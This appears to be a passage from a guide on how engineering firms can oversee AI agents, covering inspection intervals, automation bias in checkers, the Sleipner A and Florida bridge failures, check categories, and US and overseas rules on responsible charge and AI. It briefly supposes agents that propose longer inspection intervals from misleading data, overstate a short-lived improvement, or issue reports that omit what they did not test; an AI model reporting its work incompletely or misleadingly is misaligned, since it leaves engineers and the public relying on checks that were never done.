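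The work order should state what will prove the repair. For a branch near a power line, this could be a measured clearance and a photograph taken from the original position with the pole number in view. Someone other than the repair crew should confirm the repair, and should visit the site if the defect was serious. Random visits work well for the remaining orders because orders closed without a proper repair may be fairly common, unlike missed defects. If one closed order in ten is wrong, visiting 30 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong closure.

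### Setting the next interval

Inspections have to be frequent enough that a defect missed at one can still be found at a later one before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a type of crack takes six years to go from detectable to dangerous, and each inspection has an 80% chance of finding it.

| Interval | Inspections in six years | Chance that all of them miss the crack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 | 0.8% |
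| 3 years | 2 | 4% |
| 6 years | 1 | 20% |

An AI system that finds a clean record may propose inspecting every three years instead of two to save money. That makes a missed crack five times as likely, and the record may be clean only because earlier inspections missed something. The figures also assume that each inspection is independent of the last. If so, five inspections that each had an 80% chance of finding a crack would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but at Memphis there were probably five misses in a row. The chance of finding the crack must have been far lower, or the misses had a shared cause, such as the same person doing four of the inspections. A detector that examines the same view of the same weld every year can also miss a crack repeatedly for the same reason. ARDOT's review recommended that no inspector do two consecutive inspections of a bridge that depends on a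 single critical member. A firm can similarly change the camera position or the model, or send a person every other time.

Past data can also look healthy because a serious defect isn't growing. ARDOT first attributed the fracture to wear and tear, which would have meant a crack that grew gradually. Santosuosso and colleagues, whom Michael Baker had hired, found no sign of gradual growth. Two cracks, 17 and 20 centimetres long, had formed in weld repairs while the girder was being made, and the longer one went almost all the way through the 35-millimetre plate. Both then stayed the same for years, until the girder fractured in three sudden steps. An ultrasonic test in 1982 had recorded a tiny flaw in the same weld but missed both cracks. Software that sets inspection intervals from the rate of change would have had no change to measure, and would have suggested waiting longer.

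Short records are just as misleading. The five feeders averaged 298 interruptions a month before the Indian survey and had 180 in August, after it. An agent reading the log at the end of August could have reported a 40% improvement and proposed fewer inspections, but in September the number rose to 334. Masabathula and colleagues rightly conclude that their data don't show a gain in reliability.

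A firm can let an agent shorten an inspection interval on its own but require an engineer to approve a longer one. A request for a longer interval should give the date when somebody last had a clear view of the part, the measured miss rate of the method they used, and the ways the part can fail. If a part has no inspection on record, its condition counts as unknown. Santosuosso and colleagues thought another major fracture at Memphis highly unlikely but still recommended regular inspections within arm's reach and an ultrasonic test about every ten years.

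## Reviewing the work: why errors pass and which checks find them

A checker often sees a design only once before construction, whereas bridge inspectors can return the next year. Competent checkers sometimes miss serious errors, and the tidy, fluent work of AI agents probably makes this more common.

### Why competent checkers miss errors

Suppose an agent sizes a standby generator for an office building. It lists the emergency lighting, the lifts and the smoke fans, adds their loads to get 310 kilowatts, and selects a 400-kilowatt generator. The sum is right, and the agent explains its choice in a clear note. But the list omits the fire pump, which needs 110 kilowatts, so in a fire the generator would have to supply 420 kilowatts.

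A checker who goes through the list will find every line correct, because the error is a missing line. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, summarises research that distinguishes two kinds of mistake people make with automated aids. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem the aid didn't flag. Overlooking the fire pump is an error of omission.

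The checker also sees the answer before working out their own. People who have just seen a number tend to keep their own estimate close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A checker who sees "400 kilowatts" asks whether 400 is reasonable for an office building of this size, and because it is, the figure can pass even if it is wrong.

Fluent writing also makes errors easier to miss. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models' fluent explanations make their answers seem more credible. A graduate's calculation often shows where they struggled, through crossings-out or a sudden change of notation, but an agent's pages look equally tidy throughout. The same paper cites earlier research that attributes over-reliance on machines to how people allocate limited attention. If that is right, a busy checker will spend less time on the parts that look finished.

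The checker can catch the missing pump by first listing what has to keep running in a fire, then opening the schedule and looking for each item. This takes about five minutes.

### Experiments with professionals

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), one of the most relevant recent experiments on automation bias, comes from medicine. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's suggestion. The suggestion moved an expert's estimate across a threshold of 25% in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these it corrected a wrong judgement, but in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, it overturned a right one. Time pressure didn't raise that rate, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

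The rate among experts who received misleading advice must have been higher, because the AI system was right in some of the 560 assessments. The experts had also committed to their own answer before seeing the AI system's, whereas an engineering checker normally sees the agent's answer from the start.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A checker who has to write a comment, return the package and explain the delay to the project manager has a similar reason to let a doubtful item pass.

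Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Several of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to work fast. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from West Point, the American military academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks less often than the general public did.

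An experienced engineer checking a familiar kind of calculation therefore probably won't often accept a wrong answer. But the experiments with pathologists, annotators and West Point participants all measured how often people accepted something wrong. They don't show how often a professional overlooks something the AI system left out, which is the more likely failure in a review.

Data on how often checkers catch errors in engineering calculations are hard to find, so a firm that wants to know its own checkers' rate has to measure it.

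*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI system's recommendation if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. It also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An agent should therefore use its notes to help the checker find the evidence ("borehole 3, 6.2 metres, laboratory certificate 14") rather than to argue that the result is right.

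### When output outruns review

The best evidence on what happens to review when AI speeds up production comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

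| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the amount of work needing careful review tripled. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. They were not more lenient towards AI-written changes, which drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion.

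Lighter review didn't visibly damage the software. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusually high number of bug fixes. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed.

Less detailed evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said more changes had needed review since AI-written changes became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers wrote roughly half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. This suggests reviewers were paying less attention, although the number would also fall if AI systems wrote longer code for the same job.

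These findings only partly apply to engineering firms. The company had many new projects and no limits on its spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their speed-up estimates as an upper bound. Software firms can run automated tests on every change and undo a bad one in minutes. An engineering firm cannot undo a foundation that quickly, and its design errors may take years to show, so it would get even less warning that its reviews were no longer thorough enough.

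Laws and contracts often require someone to check engineering work, so a firm is more likely to have a checker sign every package after less checking than to issue a third of its packages with no human review. A firm can watch for this by recording checking hours and corrections per package. If it tracks only the number of drawings issued, it will see the gain in speed but miss the loss of checking, as happened with the software company's target.

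### How many errors remain

A simple calculation shows why volume matters. Suppose a firm produces 1,000 packages, 20 of which contain a serious error. If the originator's check finds half of the errors and the checker finds 60% of the rest, four errors remain. These rates are assumptions, chosen only to show how volume, error rate and checking interact.

| Situation | Errors made | Left after self-check | Found by the checker | Remaining |
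|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 packages | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 1,000 packages, shared blind spot | 20 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 3,000 packages, checker finds only 30% | 60 | 30 | 9 | 21 |

In the second row, the checker and the originator share a blind spot, for instance because both relied on the same model, and half of the ten errors lie in it. The checker cannot find those five and finds 60% of the other five. Even a checker who found all of the other five would still miss half of the errors, so past a certain point the firm gains more from a different kind of check than from doing the same check more carefully.

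In the third row, output has tripled and the checker, with less time for each package, finds only 30% of the errors. If the checker had still found 60%, 12 errors would remain, so the extra volume accounts for eight of the 17 additional errors and the weaker checking for nine. To get back to four remaining errors, the checker would have to find 26 of the 30, or 87%. Even if the AI agent made half as many mistakes per package as people do, about ten would remain if the checker still found only 30%.

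A firm might not notice this because the number of remaining errors per 1,000 packages rises only from four to seven. But its clients now have 21 faulty packages instead of four.

### The Sleipner A platform

Trusted software and several layers of review failed together long before AI agents, in the design of Sleipner A, the concrete base of a gas platform for the North Sea. The base sank during a test in a Norwegian fjord on 23 August 1991, within 18 minutes of a loud bang, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991). Nobody died, so there was no public inquiry, and the main findings come from Statoil, the state oil company developing the field.

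The base consisted of large concrete cylinders. The triangular gaps between them, called tricells, were open to the sea, so their walls had to hold back the water. The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements to calculate the forces. Statoil's team found that, in the area that failed, the calculation put the shear forces, which tend to slice through a wall, at 53% of their correct values.

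Canadian Consulting Engineer's *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* explains that the failed wall had no stirrups, the steel bars that resist shear, because the calculated forces were so low. If the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water.

The missing steel was hard to see on the drawings. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) describes how the engineers saved money by drawing a tricell once, with all the bars it might contain, and listing the number of bars at each level separately. A reader of the drawing would therefore have seen a fully reinforced joint, even where the number on the list was zero.

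Reviewers nearly found the problem. The engineering subcontractor and Veritec, an outside verifier, both raised concerns about distorted finite elements, which can make results inaccurate. Norwegian Contractors, which designed and built the base, had two consultants examine every case. The consultants proposed corrections elsewhere but none for the elements in the tricells, whose angles were off by 13° and 26°. The software handbook allowed up to 45°, and an earlier platform had used similar shapes. The design then passed further checks by Norwegian Contractors, Veritec and Statoil.

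This was a common-cause error because the consultants judged the elements by the same handbook and the same earlier platform as the designers, and so reached the same conclusion. After the sinking, the research institute SINTEF recalculated the forces with different software and got much higher values. Norwegian Contractors also commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

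Wackers objects to calling any of this an error. He argues that the designers did good work by the standards they had, and that the mistake became obvious only once investigators knew where to look. A marine engineering professor told him that any second-year student checking the results with a slide rule would have seen they were wrong. Both could be right, because a team can follow accepted practice and still skip a calculation that would have exposed the problem. Statoil's team noted that the computer results had received few independent evaluations. It also found that correct forces alone wouldn't have saved the platform, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

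### The Florida International University bridge

In Miami, even a separate firm using separate software missed the error. On 15 March 2018, the 174-foot main span of an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a road open to traffic and killed six people. The official account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

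The bridge was a concrete truss, with diagonal members connecting the deck to a canopy above. It failed where the last diagonal at the north end met the deck. This diagonal pushed outwards along the deck, and the designer, FIGG, had planned for a push of less than 1,000 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). Four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration later modelled the bridge in four different programs and calculated a push of 1,806 to 1,846 kips.

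FIGG also overestimated how well the joint could resist sliding. Weight pressing down on a joint helps hold it in place, so a cautious designer normally multiplies the expected weight by 0.90, but FIGG multiplied it by 1.25.

A hand estimate would have cast doubt on FIGG's figure. The span weighed about 950 US tons, or 1,900 kips, so each end carried about 950 kips. The last diagonal sloped at about 32°, which makes its horizontal push 1.6 times the vertical force, or about 1,500 kips. The usual safety factor of 1.25 on dead load raises this to 1,900 kips. This estimate is rough because some of the weight reaches the pier by other routes, but it is nearly twice what FIGG had planned for. One of FIGG's computer models had also given about 2,000 kips. FIGG didn't use that result for the joint, and the NTSB could not determine why.

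Florida's transport department required an independent review that used different programs and processes from those of the designer, FIGG. FIGG first planned to have another of its own offices do the review, but the department insisted on a separate firm. FIGG hired Louis Berger, which built its own model in a different program but analysed only the finished bridge as a whole, not the stages of construction or the joints. Louis Berger's engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time didn't allow it. The firm had cut its price from $110,000 to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven, with no change to the written scope. It still certified that the plans met the requirements.

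The software and the firm were both independent, but the review never covered the part that failed. A client can guard against this by listing every member, joint and construction stage before the review and asking the reviewer to state how they checked each one. The same list works for an AI agent, whose report may also omit what it didn't test.

The agency determined that FIGG's calculation errors were the probable cause of the collapse and that the inadequate review contributed to it. It also found that the contractor hadn't deliberately roughened the concrete at the joint, but that FIGG's plans were inconsistent about where roughening was needed.

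Cracks also appeared at the joint three weeks before the collapse and grew until they were more than 40 times as wide as engineers generally accept. FIGG decided, without peer review, to retighten the steel rods in the diagonal, and the span fell during the work.

### What each check can find

These two failures show that different checks find different errors.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses | In the two failures |
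|---|---|---|---|
| Reading it through | Contradictions, unclear notes, obvious mistakes | Omissions and wrong inputs | Reviewers read both designs and passed them |
| Hand estimate before seeing the answer | Results that are far too high or low | Small errors and local details | Might have exposed the low forces in both |
| Recalculation from source data | Old, miscopied or missing inputs | Errors in the source, or in a method that both people use | Probably little help, because the inputs weren't the main problem |
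| Different software | Bugs and poorly shaped elements | Anything left out of both models | Found Sleipner's low forces after the loss, but missed the Florida joint |
| A second AI model | Inconsistencies across long documents | Errors that both models tend to make | Neither project had one |
| Physical test | Errors in the theory as well as in the numbers | Parts and loads outside the test | Confirmed the cause at Sleipner. In Florida, engineers misread the cracks |

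A hand estimate takes far less effort than any other check that can find a serious calculation error, but it loses much of its value if the checker makes it after seeing the answer. The checker should write down a number and an acceptable range before looking at the agent's result. If the result falls outside that range, someone has to find out why before the package goes any further. Sometimes the error will be in the checker's estimate, which is also useful to know.

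A check with different software works only if the checker builds a new model from the drawings. Importing the agent's file saves a day, but it carries over the agent's supports, loads and omissions. The two programs will then produce matching results, which will look like strong evidence even if the model is wrong.

Physical tests are too slow and expensive for most design decisions, but some tests are routine, such as loading a trial pile or sending a known current through a relay's current transformer. Someone has to write down the expected result beforehand, because otherwise people can explain away a bad result, as they did with the cracks in Miami.

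### UK check categories

The *Design Manual for Roads and Bridges*, the UK's main technical standard for motorways and trunk roads, sorts structures into four check categories, so the project manager doesn't decide how independent a check must be. The Institution of Structural Engineers uses these categories in its guidance on language models.

| Category | Who checks | The Institution's rules on language models |
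|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team | The designer may use a model for grammar, formatting, and finding gaps or inconsistencies in his or her own reasoning. A chartered or licensed engineer must then check the work and accept responsibility for it |
| 2 | A separate team, which may belong to the same firm | The designer must record which model he or she used. The checker must not use that model, or any tool built on it |
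| 3 | A separate firm | The same as for category 2 |

FIGG's original plan to use another of its offices would have been category 2, and the department's requirement of a separate firm was closer to category 3.

A designer and a checker can break the ban on using the same underlying model even if their products come from two suppliers, because many firms' internal AI tools are commercial models with a different name and interface. Both products can then misread a table in the same way. Each firm therefore has to find out which model its tools run on, and ask again whenever the supplier updates them.

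The rule doesn't guarantee independence. Different models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake, as when three agents in the power-systems benchmark all failed one battery task in the same way. Both models may also receive the same wrong input, such as an outdated ground level.

It makes sense for designers to use a different model to look for gaps in their own work for categories 0 and 1 too, although the Institution doesn't tell them to. A model that left the fire pump off the list could easily miss the omission when checking the list.

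### AI as an additional checker

The Institution strongly discourages relying on a language model to decide whether a design is correct without human review, arguing that models lack the experience and judgement to recognise subtle but serious errors. Some of the evidence on building design supports this. For example, AI judges were wrong about more than half of the designs they accepted. But this is a weaker argument against using an AI check alongside human review.

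An AI checker can read all 400 pages of a specification and compare every equipment rating with the schedules, which few people do well when they are tired. If it found 40% of the errors that the human checker missed, it would cut the remaining errors in the 1,000-package example from 4 to 2.4. This would make it worth using if the false alarms didn't take up too much of the human checker's time.

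The main risk is that the human checker does less because the AI system has already checked the work. If the checker's detection rate fell from 60% to 40%, six of every ten errors would get past the human check, and 3.6 would remain after the AI check. A human checker working alone at 60% would miss four, so most of the benefit of adding the AI system would be lost. If the rate fell below about 33%, the firm would be worse off than with no AI checker. At the company studied by He et al., automated review replaced part of human review, which they attribute to reviewers being unable to keep up with the volume.

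*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether software developers who used AI more for reviews had less difficulty with the number of changes they had to review. The results didn't support the idea that AI review eliminates this difficulty. AI review may still help, because the interviews suggest that a growing workload may lead developers to adopt it.

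If the human checker records findings before seeing the AI system's list of errors, the list can't anchor the checker or make the unlisted pages seem safe. The AI system shouldn't see the originator's conclusions or a message that the design has passed another program, since models may defer to other tools much as people do. *Trusting the Tool* tests for this deference in AI systems that audit code.

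If the person and the AI system check separately, the firm can also estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the person finds 12 errors in a batch of packages and the AI system finds 10, with six errors found by both. The person found six of the AI system's ten, which suggests that the person catches 60% of errors. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, there were about 20. Together the two checkers found 16, so about four probably remain.

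The estimate assumes the two checkers miss errors independently. If both miss the same kinds of error, those errors appear on neither list, and the true number remaining could be higher. Planting known errors, as with the inspection photographs, gives a more direct measure, provided some are omissions like the missing fire pump.

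## Signing the work: professional responsibility, records and insurance

Even after good checking, some errors probably remain in a package, and a licensed professional still has to decide whether to seal it. By sealing it, the professional personally states that he or she controlled the work, not that it is free of errors, and the state can revoke the professional's licence. Architects and engineers owe their clients the skill and diligence that a reasonably prudent professional would use in similar circumstances. Legal 500 points out that this standard of care stays the same whatever tool produced the drawing.

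### Why a final review isn't enough

American engineers call this control responsible charge, and architects call it responsible control. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), describes an engineer who takes part from conception to completion and makes the engineering decisions, personally or through people they supervise. An engineer who only reviews the drawings afterwards, however carefully, doesn't meet that definition.

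Suppose a warehouse needs a concrete wall to hold back 3 metres of sandy fill under its loading yard. An AI agent designs the wall overnight, and in the morning an engineer spends two hours checking the calculation, agrees with every line and seals it. The agent assumed that drains behind the wall would keep the fill dry. If they do, the fill and the lorries on it push on each metre of wall with a force of 37 kilonewtons (kN), and the wall won't slide because friction under the base can resist 62 kN. If the drains block and water fills the soil, the push rises to about 69 kN, which is more than the friction can resist.

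An engineer who had directed the work could have asked the owner who would clean the drains. The answer might have led to a heavier wall, or to a gentle slope that needs no wall. By morning, the drains take up one line on page 4 of the calculation, and the slope doesn't appear anywhere. A reviewer may still think of the drains and the slope, but has to do so while reading a finished design that seems to work.

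NSPE calls sealing a design without having had full responsibility for it "plan-stamping" and considers it unethical. It applied the term to cases where public agencies make most of the design decisions and then expect an outside engineer to draw and seal the result, and it suggested that the agency's own engineers should seal such drawings. When an AI agent has made the decisions, there is no other engineer who could seal the drawings instead.

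Several competent people can also work on a project without any of them being responsible for the whole. The State of Minnesota describes a project on which the engineer for the precast concrete had accepted responsibility only for the components, and no licensed engineer was in responsible charge of the whole structure. Nobody had intended this, and the parties quickly fixed it. A firm that divides a building's design among several AI agents and specialists could easily make the same mistake, so it should name the person responsible for the whole before work starts.

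### Case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-2, an advisory opinion titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer, "Engineer A", had strong technical skills but was less confident in writing, and the mentor who used to review A's drafts had retired. A client asked for a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of data from a site that A had observed for over a year, and for plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure there.

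Engineer A had AI software draft a report and design documents. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles and ran searches to make sure the wording didn't copy existing text. The engineer gave the design documents only a cursory review, even though the drafting tool was new to the market and the engineer had never used it. The engineer didn't tell the client about the AI in either case. The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The client also found misaligned dimensions in the design and noticed that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

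The board judged the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had verified the text, but had put the client's information into the software without permission and had left out technical citations. For the design documents, the board found that A had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output, though it found nothing wrong with using the tool in itself.

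The board's reasoning is less clear than its verdicts. It accepted that the report was under A's direction and control largely because A had reviewed it thoroughly after the software wrote it, although reviewing work afterwards isn't enough under NSPE's own definition. A also knew the site and had gathered the data, but A had gathered the information for the design too. The main difference between the report and the design was how thoroughly A reviewed them. A firm would be unwise to take the verdict on the report as permission to let an agent do a whole job and then review it carefully. The board also says that an engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the AI, as for an intern, and should challenge and understand its output.

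The board is also a little confused about confidentiality. It says that uploading information to an "open-source interface" amounted to making it public. But a firm can run open-source software on its own computers without sending the data anywhere else, while a closed commercial service may keep what users type. The American Institute of Architects' template, *Sample Firm AI Policy*, has a more useful default, under which staff treat any tool as public until someone has personally verified its terms for handling data.

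### Does the client have to know?

The board's discussion and conclusion differ on disclosure. In the discussion, the board says that AI "fundamentally shaped" the report and the design, which warranted disclosure under the rule that engineers give credit where it is due. In the conclusion, it says that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose unless the contract required it, because AI is similar to other design software. It then recommends that engineers consider disclosing AI's role when it is significant.

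An engineer can reasonably rely on the conclusion, since it is the board's answer to the question, but it leaves open what a client ought to know. The rule about credit is a poor basis for a duty to tell the client, because engineers don't owe credit to tools such as spreadsheets. A better basis is that the client might make a different decision. *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* (Naser, 2026) proposes a test on this basis, under which information is material if a reasonable owner or authority would change a decision after learning it.

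Naser imagines an owner who turns part of a building into dense storage eighteen months after moving in. A moderate wind then cracks some partitions, and the owner claims he would have monitored the building if he had known that machine learning chose the preliminary sizes. Naser concludes that the method and its limits are material. His example doesn't quite support that, because the engineer had verified the final design by conventional analysis, and the building was equally safe with or without disclosure. The owner needed to know the load the floor could carry, and it is hard to see what he would sensibly have done differently if he had known about the machine learning.

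A firm could disclose AI use when the contract requires it, when client data will go to an outside service, and when the issued work contains a result that nobody has reproduced without AI. Disclosing every grammar correction would make the important cases harder to notice. In 2024 the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), whose members are the American licensing boards for architects, left "whether, when, and how" to declare AI use for further study, according to Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*.

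### Rules from American regulators

American regulators that have addressed AI mostly apply existing professional duties to it. NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards for engineers and surveyors, adopted Position Statement 6.10 in 2025. Under the statement, licensed professionals must perform independent checks before they use an AI output, and must not use AI to work outside their competence. NCEES also asks state boards to write their own rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that Idaho hadn't adopted it into law or rule.

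North Carolina's licensing board goes further. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require a licensee to control all the data that go into the AI system, review the work in progress as well as the final product, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

For architects, much depends on how a state defines responsible control. NCARB defines it as ultimate authority over the design and technical decisions, and the knowledge and ability to "oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. It has asked architects whether that definition works for AI. The definition in NCARB's *Rules of Conduct*, which Wyoming's rules reproduce, is stricter about timing because it requires the architect to have detailed knowledge of the documents "during their preparation". Iowa's rule, published by the Iowa Legislature (2025), requires direct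 professional knowledge and direct supervisory control. NCARB has also published model provisions on AI, which are not binding until a state adopts them. According to Legal 500, neither NCARB nor the professional societies have set a nationally binding method for verifying AI output.

Since 8 June 2026, a binding rule has prohibited Mississippi architects from delegating critical decision-making to AI, automated systems or other technological tools, according to the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Rules* (2026). The board's summary doesn't define "critical". Read literally, the rule could cover even a conventional program that selects the cheapest beam.

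The table shows whether an agent could do a whole design under each of these texts, with a professional reviewing only the result. The answers are interpretations, not rulings by the bodies that wrote the texts.

| Source | Status | Could an agent do the whole job, with review only at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE's definition of responsible charge | A society's position | No. The engineer must take part in the decisions |
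| NCEES statement 6.10 | Advice to boards and licensees | Unlikely. Thorough checks meet part of it, but professionals must also oversee "all critical processes" |
| North Carolina guidelines | A state board's guidelines | No. The licensee must review work in progress and control the inputs |
| NCARB's current definition | A model for state rules | Unclear. It allows delegation, but the architect must oversee and integrate the decisions |
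| Mississippi rule | Binding on its architects | Only if the architect has already made every critical decision |

The design-profession regulators' joint statement on AI is too general to include in the table. The leaders of the Interorganizational Council on Regulation approved it on 14 January 2026. The council brings together the regulators of architecture, engineering, surveying, landscape architecture and interior design. CLARB, the landscape architecture member, writes in its summary of the statement that AI can support practice but can't replace professional judgement, ethical responsibility or accountability. A council for specialist certification adopted a similarly broad policy in March, which emphasises transparency, accountability and verifiability, according to Missouri S&T's *Engineering certification board adopts AI and ethics policies* (2026).

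More rules may follow, though not necessarily more detailed ones. Mondaq's *One AI Policy, Dozens Of Professions* describes a New Jersey bill that would create one model AI policy for all the state's licensed professions, from physicians to engineers. Each licensing board would then have about nine months to adapt it. Mondaq warns that a policy general enough to cover every profession may give too little guidance to any of them. The bill hadn't passed either chamber by October 2026.

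### Reproducing the work without AI

North Carolina's reproduction rule is the most demanding of these, and what it requires depends on the task. The sensible reading is that the engineer could reach the same engineering result by other means, not that they could get the same words from a language model, which may not produce them twice. An engineer can repeat the sliding check on the warehouse wall in ten minutes with a calculator. Nobody could repeat a study of thousands of power-line outages by hand, but an engineer could run the same cases in ordinary network software. If a neural network has estimated the ore between boreholes, the engineer may have no other way to get the same figure, so the guidelines would seem to rule out sealing it.

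But the rule requires only that the engineer be able to reproduce the result, so an engineer could seal a wrong answer without ever checking it. The NCEES statement requires an independent check, although it doesn't define "independent". A firm that wants to satisfy both should have someone recalculate the important results from the source data.

The rule on inputs is harder for agents to follow. North Carolina's licensees may use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. An agent that searches the project folders may open a file that no licensee has verified. The firm can prevent this by giving the agent a fixed set of verified files for each run and no access to the rest. If the agent needs anything else, it has to stop and request it.

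Stopping also helps the engineer meet the duty to review work in progress. For the warehouse wall, the engineer could choose between a wall and a slope before the agent starts, approve the loads and soil values before it calculates anything, and look at the first complete design before it draws the details. The job would take two or three days instead of one night, because the agent has to wait for answers. The engineer may spend only an hour or two more on it, and can honestly say who made the decisions.

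### Other countries

Canadian guidance is similar. The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada says in its statement on AI that AI doesn't replace the architect's duty of care or accountability for work done under their supervision. For engineers, the closest fit may be the duties of an engineer who delegates design to another but keeps the liability. According to Construction Canada's *Engineering Associations have Processes for Delegated Design*, the delegating engineer must stay actively involved in decisions, communicate as the work develops, be available for questions and carry out documented reviews. An agent can fit into this arrangement if the firm gives it a way to ask questions.

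Britain has no general equivalent of the American engineer's seal, and its law doesn't reserve most engineering design for licensed people. Clients' contracts and technical standards, such as the check categories for roads and bridges, set more of the requirements. In Queensland, Australia, the Professional Engineers Act 2002 generally allows only registered engineers, or people under their direct supervision, to carry out professional engineering services. Direct supervision means directing, overseeing and evaluating the work as it goes on. An engineer who looked only at an AI agent's final output would struggle to call that direct supervision.

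The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The supplier must manage the system's risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The utility that uses it must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July.

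An agent that changes protection settings on a live network could well fall into this class. An agent that drafts settings for an engineer to check probably doesn't, because the relay provides the protection and the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a person's assessment. If a utility later lets the drafting agent load its own settings, the utility may take on new legal duties as well as the technical risk.

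### Better documents or licensed developers

Naser thinks existing law is enough. He argues that machine learning leaves an engineer's obligations unchanged but creates a documentation problem. In one of his thought experiments, two engineers issue identical designs for steel connections. The first verifies the machine learning results by hand or bounds them with simple methods, explains every departure from them, and states where the model is valid. The second copies results from a supplier's web portal, adds a few spot checks, and cites the supplier's claim of 95% reliability.

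Naser predicts that courts would judge the first engineer by the ordinary standard for professional services. The second might face an accusation of plan-stamping and claims under product liability law, which can make a supplier liable for a defective product without any negligence. The accusation of plan-stamping seems more plausible than the product claim, which may be hard to win because American courts have mostly treated engineers' designs as services.

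In its position statement on AI, NSPE says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would include the people who built the supplier's portal. Naser expects only that a claimant might sue the supplier alongside the engineer, arguing that both delivered a defective product. NSPE represents licensed engineers, so it has an interest in more work needing a licence. It would also be hard to decide which of the many people behind a general language model have a "direct impact" on a particular bridge.

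The choice between these views depends mostly on whether the engineer who seals the work can find the developer's mistakes. A competent engineer can find them in the warehouse wall, so licensing the developer would add little there. An agent that acts on live equipment leaves no time for a final review, so the competence of whoever set its limits matters much more. Without waiting for a law, a firm can put a licensed engineer, instead of the IT department alone, in charge of the agent's instructions, tools and access level.

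Naser's experiments show how a file might look to a court. They can't show that documentation makes buildings safer, because he deliberately kept the physical design the same in each pair. Engineers who have to record how they tested each result will probably test more of them, but the experiments don't show that.

### A completed verification record

A verification record is a file note of what the AI system contributed and how someone tested it. Some states already require records of supervision. New Jersey, for example, requires engineers to keep the records needed to show that they personally directed their subordinates' work (*N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1*). An AI agent may not legally count as a subordinate, but treating it as a tool makes its decisions the engineer's own, so the engineer has no less reason to keep records.

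AIA's sample policy asks firms to record the tool, its purpose, the date, and who reviewed and approved the result. This is a reasonable minimum, but it would let someone write "reviewed" after skimming the page. Legal 500 suggests also recording the test, the source and the result, which make the record worth keeping. The example below is for the warehouse wall.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Document | Wall W2, sliding check, calculation 14, revision B. Used on drawing S-21 |
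| AI contribution | The agent chose trial dimensions and drafted the calculation on 29 September. The brief, model version and system log are in the job file |
| Decisions made by the engineer | Concrete wall instead of a slope; drained fill, because the owner has agreed in writing to inspect the drains every year. R.M., 28 September |
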